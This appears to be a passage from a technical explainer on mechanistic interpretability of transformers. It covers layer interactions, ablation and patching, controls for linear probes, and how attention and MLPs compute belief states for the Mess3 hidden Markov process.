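The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and set size. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level until the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens. Layers therefore come to depend on one another during training, which is evidence against the idea that a trained Transformer is a stack of nearly independent refinements.

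For a set of six layers, $U_T$ combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, one for each subset of the five earlier layers in the set. If these versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, the normalised value would be about 5.7, compared with 1.4 for a pair. The rise from 0.62 for pairs to 0.98 for sets of six in the trained Pythia-410M is therefore not evidence that six-layer interactions are stronger, and Kim and Lim advise against comparing set sizes. Most of the 32 versions also come from states that the last layer never receives in ordinary use, so some of the growth during training may reflect specialised layers failing on such input.

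A large value doesn't require any layer to combine information in a sophisticated way either. Add a third layer to the example that simply halves the margin, by writing $-0.5h$. The final margin is 1.75 and the connected component of all three layers is

$$1.75 - (3.5 + 1.5 + 1) + (3 + 2 + 0) - 0 = 0.75$$

The third layer's write has size 1.75, so the normalised value is 0.43. This three-layer interaction exists only because the third layer rescales the interaction between the first two.

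Kim and Lim then tested whether the component matters for the output. They subtracted $U_T$ from the state just after the last layer of the set and let the remaining layers run. In the two-layer example, this would change the final margin from 3.5 to 5. Both layers still add to the state, but layer 2 adds what it would have added if layer 1 had not run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

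Deleting the connected component did more damage than the random-vector control in all 35 combinations. For pairs in Pythia-410M, it multiplied perplexity by 11.8, compared with 3.5 for the control. For sets of three in Pythia-6.9B, the factors were 809 and 2.0. In Amber-7B the gap was much smaller, with factors of 1.1 and 1.04 for sets of four.

The consistency is impressive, but a random vector is a weak control. Mudarisov and colleagues found that predictions are far more sensitive to some directions than to others, and a random vector mostly misses the sensitive ones. A stronger control would delete an equally long part of an ordinary write. Without that control, the experiment shows that the component lies in directions that affect the output, but not that it matters more than other parts of the layers' writes.

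A weak interaction between layers doesn't make them safe to remove, because each may contribute a lot on its own. In Pythia-1B, removing the adjacent pair with the weakest interaction, near the bottom of the model, raised perplexity from 30 to 233, while removing the pair with the strongest interaction raised it only to 91. The measurements also cover only adjacent layers, so they would not detect an early layer storing information that a much later layer uses.

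### Suppressing attention or MLPs from one layer onwards

Another kind of ablation removes everything from layer $k$ to the top. If researchers skip whole layers at every position, the final state is $h_{k-1}$ and the output is exactly the logit-lens readout after layer $k-1$, so the ablation provides no new information. In the example, stopping before layer 1 gives 0 and stopping before layer 2 gives 3.

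Suppressing only the attention or only the MLPs is more informative, because the other sublayer still runs. If the prediction stays the same without attention from layer $k$ onwards, it no longer depends on new information from other positions. Likewise, a prediction that stays the same without the MLPs in those layers no longer depends on their processing.

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, tried this on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They set either all the attention outputs or all the MLP outputs to zero from a chosen layer upwards. They then recorded the new rank of the token that the intact model had ranked first, along with the change in the entropy of the prediction. These are their results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", with layers counted from 1 (they count from 0):

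| First suppressed layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 21 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |

They conclude that attention mainly gathers context and steers the prediction, while the MLPs refine and stabilise it. The first rows fit this, since attention is vital in layer 1 and much less so in layers 2 to 24. But from layer 11 onwards the two measures conflict. Removing the MLPs leaves the original token at rank 1 or 2, which is mostly better than removing attention does, but it changes the entropy far more. On this prompt, the late MLPs affect the model's confidence more than which token comes first.

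A second experiment suppressed attention at every position except the last and measured predictions at the earlier positions. In the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", suppressing attention from layer 2 changed the entropy at "recognition" by 7.8, and suppressing it from layer 24 changed the entropy by 0.2.

Part of that decline comes from the method, since suppression from layer 2 removes 23 attention outputs and suppression from layer 24 removes one. The decline also wasn't steady. At "symbolic", suppression from layer 3 changed the entropy by 0.4, but suppression from layer 11, which leaves more of the model intact, changed it by 2.4. The margin between the top two tokens changed more with suppression from layer 3 (2.6) than from layer 11 (0.1).

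This makes it hard to name a layer after which a prediction has settled. Nishikawa and colleagues define such a layer as the first from which suppression always keeps the output within a fixed tolerance of the original, but they set no tolerance and report no values. They show results for only two prompts in one model. They also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from removing constant vectors that the rest of the network depends on. Mean ablation would test for this.

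### Patching between two runs

Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The two inputs usually differ in a single detail, so the result shows which activations carry that detail. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the final margins on inputs A and B, and let $M_{\text{patched}}$ be the margin on B after copying an activation from A. The normalised recovery score is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_B}{M_A - M_B}$$

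A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the margin of A.

Suppose layer 1 in the example writes +3 on input A and −1 on input B, so that the final margins are 3.5 and 1.5. Copying layer 1's write from A into the run on B gives 3.5, a recovery of 1. Copying layer 2's write instead gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, a recovery of −1, because layer 2 partly offsets the difference that layer 1 creates and so writes less on A than on B. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) set negative scores to zero, which makes charts easier to read but hides layers that reduce the difference. The score is also unstable when the two margins are almost equal, so they use only pairs of inputs on which the model gives different answers.

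The inputs are short stories about family relations, such as who is whose brother, and the paired story changes one relation. Patching here copies the whole state at one position after a given layer, rather than only that layer's write. A high score at the changed word means that the rest of the computation still depends on what is stored there, while a high score at the last word means that the information has already arrived. The scores trace how information moves through the model, but they don't identify the layer responsible, because the state contains the writes of all the layers so far. Comparing the scores before and after a layer, or patching its write alone, comes closer to identifying it.

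Interactions between components are still a problem with patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect usually credited to a patched component also includes its interactions with other components. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, these interactions caused patching to miss some components and exaggerate the importance of others.

Patching and ablation can also give different results for the same component. On input B, copying in layer 1's write from A changes that write by 4, from −1 to +3, while zeroing it changes it by only 1. Layer 2 halves both changes, so the final margin rises by 2 under patching and by 0.5 under ablation. Patching measures how much a component differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank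 Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither number limits the other when components add independently to the output.

When components are redundant, patching can make each one look decisive while ablation makes it look unnecessary, even without self-repair. Suppose two components each add −0.5 to the margin on input B, for a total of −1, and each adds +1 on input A. Patching either component's output from A into B raises the margin by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the answer. Zero-ablating either one raises the margin only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

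Khemais found a similar disagreement in a four-layer toy Transformer. Each sequence lists three pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a symbol, and the model must give the value paired with the right key. The symbol is the key itself after one marker and a code for a different key after the other. The code is the same in every sequence.

In one trained model, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two formats gave a median recovery of 1.04 and flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. Ablating the same site left 57 per cent of the coded inputs correct. The model got the other 43 per cent wrong, so the site still mattered. In nearly all of these errors, the model read the coded symbol literally, so it could still look up values but had stopped decoding. The ablation edited the weights to remove only the directions in which the MLP's output differed most between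 the formats, not the whole output. The two methods may disagree partly because they replaced different amounts of the output.

Another of the trained models shows that a single ablation can be misleading. Ablating one attention head made the model wrongly decode plain symbols on 93 per cent of the plain inputs tested, while it still answered 96 per cent of the coded inputs correctly. When the MLP of the same layer was ablated as well, the model answered almost all the plain inputs correctly but treated 98 per cent of the coded symbols as plain. The first ablation suggests that the head prevents unnecessary decoding, while the second suggests that the head and the MLP carry out the decoding together. Only this model, of the five tested this way, showed both failures.

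## How can a layer measurement be checked?

Direct attribution, ablation and patching can rank the same layers differently, and a flaw in the experiment can distort any of these measurements. Researchers can apply all three methods to the same four-layer toy Transformer and add a control for each likely error. The protocol in the table combines practices from several studies.

| Step | Likely error | Control |
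|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculate the correct distribution at every position | A good readout looks bad because the next token happened to be unlikely | Divergence from the correct distribution |
| 2. Train about five models with different random seeds | One training run is unusual | Separate results for each model |
| 3. Compare the final output with the correct distribution | The model has not learned the task | New sequences and the score of a model that ignores the context |
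| 4. Record the state after every attention and MLP sublayer | The software returns the wrong vector | Sum of all writes against the final state |
| 5. Read every state in at least two ways | The result comes from the readout, the architecture or the input | Untrained models, shuffled labels and held-out sequences |
| 6. Compute direct contributions | A later layer erases a contribution | Inputs with different correct answers |
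| 7. Ablate each layer and each pair of layers | Any disturbance would do the same damage, or one layer hides the loss of another | Random vectors of equal length and several replacement values |
| 8. Rank the layers by each measure | An average describes none of the models | Rankings for each trained and untrained model |

### Has the model learned the task?

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) used many of these controls on two-layer Transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states are invisible, but each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The models in the paper had four states and six symbols. In the easy version, three of the states each produce one symbol at least 72 per cent of the time. In the hard version, no state produces any symbol more than 25 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the correct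 probabilities for the next symbol at every position. For example, one symbol in the easy version has a probability of 0.24 at the first position. If it appears there, its probability at the second position is 0.49.

Training stopped once the loss on new sequences was within 0.02 nats per token of the lowest possible value. This limit is too loose for the hard version. That version's published probabilities imply that a model that always predicted the symbols' long-run frequencies would meet the limit, because even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would lower its loss by only about 0.019 nats. The hard-version models ended 0.019 nats above the minimum on average, so they may have learned little more than these frequencies.

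A safer measure is how much of the gap the model has closed between the loss from ignoring the sequence and the lowest achievable loss. For the two-symbol Markov chain from earlier, these losses are 0.97 and 0.79 bits, so a model with a loss of 0.80 bits has closed more than 90 per cent of the gap.

A researcher can also record the wrong state without noticing. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns that for Pythia models, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states comes after the final normalisation, whereas an ablation changes the state before it. The researcher could then probe one vector and ablate another. Comparing the final state with the sum of $h_0$ and all the recorded writes reveals the mistake, because the two should be equal apart from rounding.

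### What should a readout be compared with?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for neural networks, which is to apply the same method to networks with random weights. If $B$ random networks are tested and $n$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

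$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. In one experiment, linear probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT. But the results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* shows that shuffled labels are a weaker control. The experiment grouped the states after layer 2 into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and estimated transition probabilities by counting how often one cluster followed another. The table gives the average KL divergence between these estimates and the true probabilities on held-out sequences, so lower values are better.

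| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, untrained models do almost as well as the trained one, probably because the latest symbol already reveals much about the state and the residual stream carries that symbol from the embedding. The comparison with shuffled labels is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the transitions between hidden states. Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version.

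Linear probes for the belief state did not show even that difference. In the medium version, their average error was 0.0246 with trained models and 0.0247 with untrained ones. A probe that received only the last four symbols had a lower error, 0.0114. Fitting a probe directly to recent tokens is therefore a useful additional check.

A probe can also miss information that is present. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) shrank one component of a set of belief states to 3 per cent of its size. An ordinary least-squares probe still explained 95 per cent of that component's variance, but a probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 14 per cent. Information can be spread over several layers too, as *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* found for the belief states of some processes. A probe fitted to all the layers' states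 together can detect it.

### Checking ablations and rankings

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons" in pretrained language models, so step 7 uses several replacement values.

Random vectors of equal length are only a weak control, as the previous section explained. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* also swapped in states from other sequences. Unlike random vectors, these states occur in the model's ordinary use. In the medium version, a state from the same cluster changed the output by 0.007 nats on average and one from a different cluster by 0.080, so the clusters reflect a difference that matters for the output.

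Ablating layers in pairs detects layers that can stand in for each other. Suppose layers 2 and 3 each write a 1 when a certain symbol is present, and layer 4 gives the right answer if it receives a 1 from either. Removing layer 2 or layer 3 alone changes nothing, so each has a total effect of zero, but removing both makes the model fail. A four-layer model has only six pairs to test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that tests of sufficiency fail on this arrangement too. Layers 2 and 3 are each enough without the other, and preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help because the two explanations are equally small. But if a researcher makes layer 2 write a 1 when the symbol is absent, the answer changes, which shows that layer 4 reads layer 2's write. The same test works for layer 3.

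Four layers can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings match exactly about 4 per cent of the time. Agreement between two measures in a single model is therefore only modest evidence. Agreement across several models is stronger evidence, unless untrained models produce the same ranking. Disagreement can also be informative, since a gap between a layer's direct contribution and its total effect can show that the layer supplies an intermediate result.

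Averaging results over models can hide why they differ. In Jiang's experiments with four-layer Mamba models, which process sequences without attention, probes for bracket depth were almost equally accurate at several layers, and the highest score was at layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others (2 and 3 in the paper, which counts from 0). Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy above chance by 12 to 14 per cent at layer 3 and not at all at layer 4. An average would make the models look inconsistent, although the difference came only from which of the nearly tied layers was chosen. Jiang therefore always picks the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

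### Why decodable does not mean used

Li and colleagues trained four-layer Transformers on hidden Markov models whose states have two parts. They then fine-tuned the models to output a symbol that matched the first part. Several symbols were equally correct, and which one appeared in a training example did not depend on the second part.

One way to test whether the models still used the second part was to swap histories that differed only in the symbols carrying information about it. This test doesn't depend on a probe finding the right direction. After fine-tuning, the swap affected the model's choice only 15 per cent as much as before. But linear probes recovered the information about the second part that is relevant to the next token at 98 per cent of the original level. The models also still used this information to predict the next token, so whether a model uses something can depend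 on which output is measured.

Models can also keep information that no longer helps with any prediction. In *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the data source included a random event, called a coin, that affected the sequence only for a while. The author expected the model to discard the coin's result once it stopped mattering, but the result remained in the residual stream. Deleting the direction that separated the coin's two outcomes did not affect accuracy at that point. Deleting it while the coin still mattered raised the loss, which shows that the deletion could affect the model's predictions.

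Narrowing the residual stream was not enough to make the model discard the coin's result, probably because attention could recompute it from earlier tokens. With many coins, narrower models discarded the oldest results first.

The post gives no effect sizes, and deleting a single direction may leave the information elsewhere in the state. But the design of the task supports the conclusion even without the ablation, because once the coin no longer affects later tokens, it cannot affect the output of a model that predicts them correctly.

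### Does deleting a probe's direction show what a model needs?

A common test fits a linear probe and removes the component of the state along its direction. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

Deleting the direction that a probe reads may not remove the information from the state. Suppose the state holds the same number twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model fails if its later layers read the first copy but works normally if they read the second. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't, but both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information.

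Jiang tested this in Transformers and four other kinds of sequence model, each with four layers and a width of 128, using four seeds. The three tasks were to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, and the nesting depth of brackets. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly fitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On the bracket task, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy after the deletion, even though the new probe worked as well as the original. On the other two tasks, they lost at most 4.9 per cent.

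Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. As a control, the same number of random dimensions were deleted. These are the average results for the Transformers, with layers counted from 1 and losses given as a share of accuracy above chance:

| Task | Layer | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
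|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4 | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Rearrangements | 4 | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | 1 | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |

Single-direction ablation had therefore made important information look unnecessary on the first two tasks. These results are less surprising given that only the final normalisation and the output step come after layer 4. The output step is normally linear, so it can hardly succeed once linear probes fail. The one exception was a Mamba model trained on parity. After 23 deletions, a new probe was barely better than chance, but the model still solved the task, presumably because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

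The bracket task is a better test of whether later layers use the directions, because three later layers still have to run. The control shows that deleting 100 of 128 dimensions is too destructive to be informative. After 32 deletions, the loss was 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions. This is good evidence that later layers use the deleted directions. It doesn't prove that they need the depth information itself, because the deletions did not fully remove it and may have removed other information too.

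A probe can work best at one layer even though deleting its direction lowers accuracy most at another. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 12, but deleting its direction lowered accuracy most at layer 8, by an average of 30 percentage points.

### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Even a complete set of measurements may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to check every possible sub-network.

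They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be described as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

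As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

One reply is that two-input XOR is a simple task for a network. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A toy task with known intermediate results and many possible inputs should reduce the number further, because an explanation must match all of those results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that if at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can rule out others but never create new ones.

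Compiled models narrow the choice further because the program fixes what each layer does. But a measure that passes this test may still leave several equally good explanations of an ordinarily trained model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that perform the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A single circuit is therefore more reliable evidence of what a model computes than of which layer computes it. Because there are far fewer sets of layers than sets of neurons, researchers can test all 16 sets of layers in a four-layer model and report every set that is sufficient, instead of choosing one.

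## How do attention and MLP divide the work in a one-layer model of a hidden Markov process?

Several explanations can fit the same measurements, so it helps to have a theory that predicts an intermediate state before anyone measures it. A one-layer Transformer has only one such state, $h'_1$, between attention and the MLP. For a family of hidden Markov models called Mess3, researchers can calculate what $h'_1$ should contain if attention can only add up separate pieces of evidence, and what the final state $h_1$ should contain if the model predicts correctly.

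### Belief states in the Mess3 process

Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays where it is with probability $1-2x$. The resulting state produces its own symbol with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other symbols with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the process stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time, and each state produces its own symbol 60 per cent of the time.

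An observer who sees only the symbols updates the belief state, or the probability of each hidden state, in two steps. First, the process may have moved, so the belief drifts back towards one third for each state. In Mess3, one step multiplies the distance from one third by $1-3x$, which is 0.55 in this example. Second, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability that this state would produce the new symbol, and rescales the results to sum to one. If $T^{(z)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another and producing symbol $z$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, both steps together are

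$$b_d = \frac{b_{d-1}\,T^{(z_d)}}{b_{d-1}\,T^{(z_d)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

Suppose the sequence is 0, 0, 0. The belief in state 0 starts at 0.333, and the first symbol raises it to 0.6. It then drifts to $0.333 + 0.55 \times 0.267 = 0.48$. The second symbol raises it to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.48}{0.6 \times 0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.52} = 0.735$$

After another drift, the third symbol brings it to 0.788.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form the belief-state geometry of the process. For Mess3, this geometry is a fractal because each new symbol squeezes the whole set of earlier beliefs into a smaller, bent copy of itself, and the next symbol does the same to that copy.

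### Does a Transformer represent these beliefs?

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* trained a four-layer model with a residual stream of width 64 on Mess3, with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. A linear regression from the final residual stream to the exact belief states reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The result held when the regression was fitted on 20 per cent of the data and tested on the other 80 per cent. The error also fell during the model's training, so the architecture alone does not explain the fit.

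Another process in the paper, RRXOR, repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A regression on all layers together could still distinguish these states in the model's activations. Distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not the distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore stores differences that matter only for later tokens, which a prediction trajectory cannot show.

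In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained Mess3 network uses the directions that such a regression relies on. They chose a target belief, moved the state after the final normalisation along a probe's directions until the probe's output matched that belief, and compared the model's new output with the correct prediction for that belief. They did this with an ordinary least-squares probe and with a ridge probe, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.

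| Probe | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The least-squares probe read beliefs about 40 times more accurately, but steering along its directions barely changed the output. To explain this, Emneby and colleagues looked at the weight a probe gives to each principal direction of the data. With $n$ data points, it is

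$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

Suppose two directions both have a covariance of 0.0001 with the belief, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 0.000001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.0001 and 100. A tiny movement along the second direction can then completely change the probe's reading while barely affecting the model. In the real network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which may be little more than rounding error, accounted for 92 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out sequences did not reveal the problem, because the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate there.

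The ridge probe's success is good evidence that the output depends on a linear representation of belief. But the triangle it recovers is visibly distorted, so that representation is less exact than the original picture suggested. Neither experiment shows how the layers compute the belief, because only the unembedding comes after the final normalisation.

### Why can't attention do the full update?

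In the full update, the effect of a symbol depends on the symbols before it. In the sequence 0, 0, 0, the first symbol raises the belief in state 0 by 0.267, the second by 0.255 and the third by 0.234. Calculating the third increase requires knowing the belief after the second symbol.

Attention in layer 1 processes all positions at once, so it has no finished belief to start from. At position $d$, a single head adds

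$$\sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s$$

where $A_{d,s}$ is the attention weight on position $s$, and $v_s$ is the value vector from that position after the head's output matrix. In the first layer, the head computes $v_s$ from the embedding at $s$, which contains that position's symbol and location but nothing about earlier symbols. Apart from the normalisation that makes the weights sum to one, each weight depends only on the two positions it connects. The head can therefore carry a piece of evidence forward and change its strength, but it can't reassess the evidence in light of the other symbols.

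Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating looks like under this restriction. Let $S_d$ be the hidden state at position $d$, $Z_s$ the symbol at position $s$, and $\pi$ the belief before any symbols, which is one third for each state. Their constrained update is

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \pi\big]$$

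Each bracketed term is the correction an observer would make after seeing only the symbol at position $s$. For Mess3, the correction from a symbol $n$ places back is the correction for a new symbol multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$, because the hidden state has had $n$ chances to move since then.

With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, a new 0 adds 0.267 to the belief in state 0. The 0 before it adds $0.55 \times 0.267 = 0.147$, and the one before that adds $0.3025 \times 0.267 = 0.081$. After three 0s, the constrained belief is

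$$0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 + 0.081 = 0.827$$

(the terms are rounded). The table compares it with the full Bayesian belief.

| Symbols seen | Belief in state 0 just before the last symbol | Full Bayesian belief | Constrained sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.480 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.554 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A very long run of 0s | 0.600 | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained sum correctly shrinks old evidence by the same factor as the full update. Its error comes from adding the same amount for every new 0, even when the observer already expects state 0. The approximation works best when $\alpha$ is close to one third, because each symbol is then weak evidence, and multiplying by weak evidence is nearly the same as adding a small correction.

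The paper also writes the correction using a transition matrix with each row normalised separately. This version gives 0.522 after the first 0 instead of 0.6, so it isn't equivalent. But in Mess3 it only shrinks every correction by the same factor, so the predicted shape is unchanged.

### What attention learned

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer model for each of many combinations of $\alpha$ and $x$. Each model had a residual stream of width 64, an MLP of width 256 and one or two attention heads, and was trained on about 15 million tokens. They then recorded the residual stream for every possible sequence of up to ten symbols and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Unlike a probe, this analysis is not fitted to the belief states, so it has less freedom to produce the expected picture.

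The states after attention formed a fractal that differed clearly from the correct belief geometry and resembled the one predicted by the constrained update. In the model with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the value vectors fell into three groups, one for each symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights depended very little on the symbols and were multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back in the sequence.

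Attention weights must sum to one, so they can't be 1, 0.55 and 0.3025, which sum to 1.85. But only the product of weight and value vector has to match the theory, so a larger weight can go with a shorter vector. In the trained model, position 2 gave an unusually large weight to position 1, and the value vector at position 1 was correspondingly short. The current symbol also contributes through its embedding, which is already in the residual stream. The theory requires the embedding and what the head adds by attending to its own position to sum to the full correction for a new symbol.

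These relationships held except at the first two positions, where the embeddings lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain this. They had noticed the decay in the attention weights before working out the detailed theory, so the decay is not an independent test of it. The match in the lengths of the value vectors is better evidence for the theory. The fractals match closely for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and less closely outside that range. Simplex (2025), the organisation where two of the researchers work, describes the fit as good but not perfect.

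### What is left for the MLP?

The MLP processes each position separately, so any information it uses from earlier symbols must already be in $h'_1$. The MLP stretched some regions of the first fractal and compressed others, and the resulting states closely resembled the correct belief geometry.

After 0, 0, 0, the MLP has to lower the belief in state 0 from 0.827 to 0.788. The sequence 0, 0, 1 needs a different correction:

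| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained sum | 0.427 | 0.486 | 0.086 |
| Full Bayesian belief | 0.383 | 0.463 | 0.154 |

Most of the change here is an increase for state 2, which the sum had nearly ruled out because none of the symbols was a 2. A single linear map can't make the right correction everywhere, so this step requires a nonlinear sublayer.

These changes to the belief have little effect on the prediction. After 0, 0, 0, the correct probability that the next symbol is 0 is 0.433, and the constrained belief implies 0.442. A uniform prediction over the three symbols is 0.022 nats from the correct distribution, while the constrained belief's prediction is 0.00015 nats from it, which closes 99 per cent of the gap. For 0, 0, 1, it closes 85 per cent. These figures assume a perfect readout of the belief, and a trained MLP may also help turn the belief into suitable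 logits. Still, at these settings, attention could account for nearly all of the improvement in prediction while the MLP produces the most striking change in geometry.

The MLP becomes more important when each symbol is strong evidence. With the settings of the earlier four-layer model, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the constrained sum for state 0 after two 0s is 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. The correct belief is 0.975.

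Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive the function that the MLP computes, and the constrained sum may not be enough information for an exact correction. Consider two sequences of ten symbols, again with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$:

| Sequence | Constrained sum for states 0, 1, 2 | Full Bayesian belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1111111110 | 0.438, 0.524, 0.038 | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 |
| 1111001001 | 0.436, 0.527, 0.038 | 0.378, 0.476, 0.146 |

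The sums are almost identical, but the correct beliefs differ by about 0.05 in two of the states. If the MLP received only the sum, its output would have to change very sharply in response to tiny differences. It could separate the sequences more easily if the residual stream also encoded the latest symbol in a direction outside the plane of the triangle. The account of attention doesn't include such an encoding, so either the MLP's correction is approximate or the MLP uses something that the theory leaves out.

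### A test with alternating signs

The theory's prediction is more distinctive when $x$ is greater than one third, because $1-3x$ is then negative. At $x = 0.5$, the process changes state at every step. If it was in state 0 one step ago, it can't be there now, but if it was there two steps ago, it is there now with probability 0.5, which is more than one third. The corrections from successively older symbols should therefore have weights of 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on.

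A single head can't produce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative. It could reverse its value vectors to push the belief away from the state suggested by the previous symbol, while the embedding supplies the correction for the current symbol. But it would also push the belief away from the state suggested by the symbol two places back, unless it gave that symbol no weight. Two heads can produce the pattern if one pushes the belief towards the states suggested by symbols at even distances and the other pushes it away from those suggested by symbols at odd distances.

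In the experiments, one-head models with $x$ above one third predicted less well and represented the belief geometry incompletely. With two heads, the geometry at $x = 0.5$ closely matched the correct one. The second head's added parameters could also have helped, but they alone would not explain why the two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions and their combined effect alternated in sign as predicted.

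This is the strongest evidence for the account of attention, because the theory predicts when one head should no longer be enough and what the second should do. The evidence for the MLP's role is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing the states before and after the MLP.

### Beyond Mess3 and one layer

The constrained update cannot describe every hidden Markov process. In RRXOR, no single earlier bit gives any information about the current hidden state. Two bits together determine the third, but given only one of them, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All corrections from earlier positions are therefore zero, and the equation implies that attention contributes nothing. Yet a Transformer can learn this process, so its attention must carry information that is useful only in combination. Attention may bring the two bits to the same position, where an MLP combines them.

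Mess3 is also unusually convenient because all its corrections fade at the same rate. Other processes can have several rates, and language has long-range structure that a weight based mainly on distance wouldn't capture. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found that a linear probe could read belief states from a model trained on natural-looking text with an added hidden Markov variable, but this doesn't show that attention computes them in the same way.

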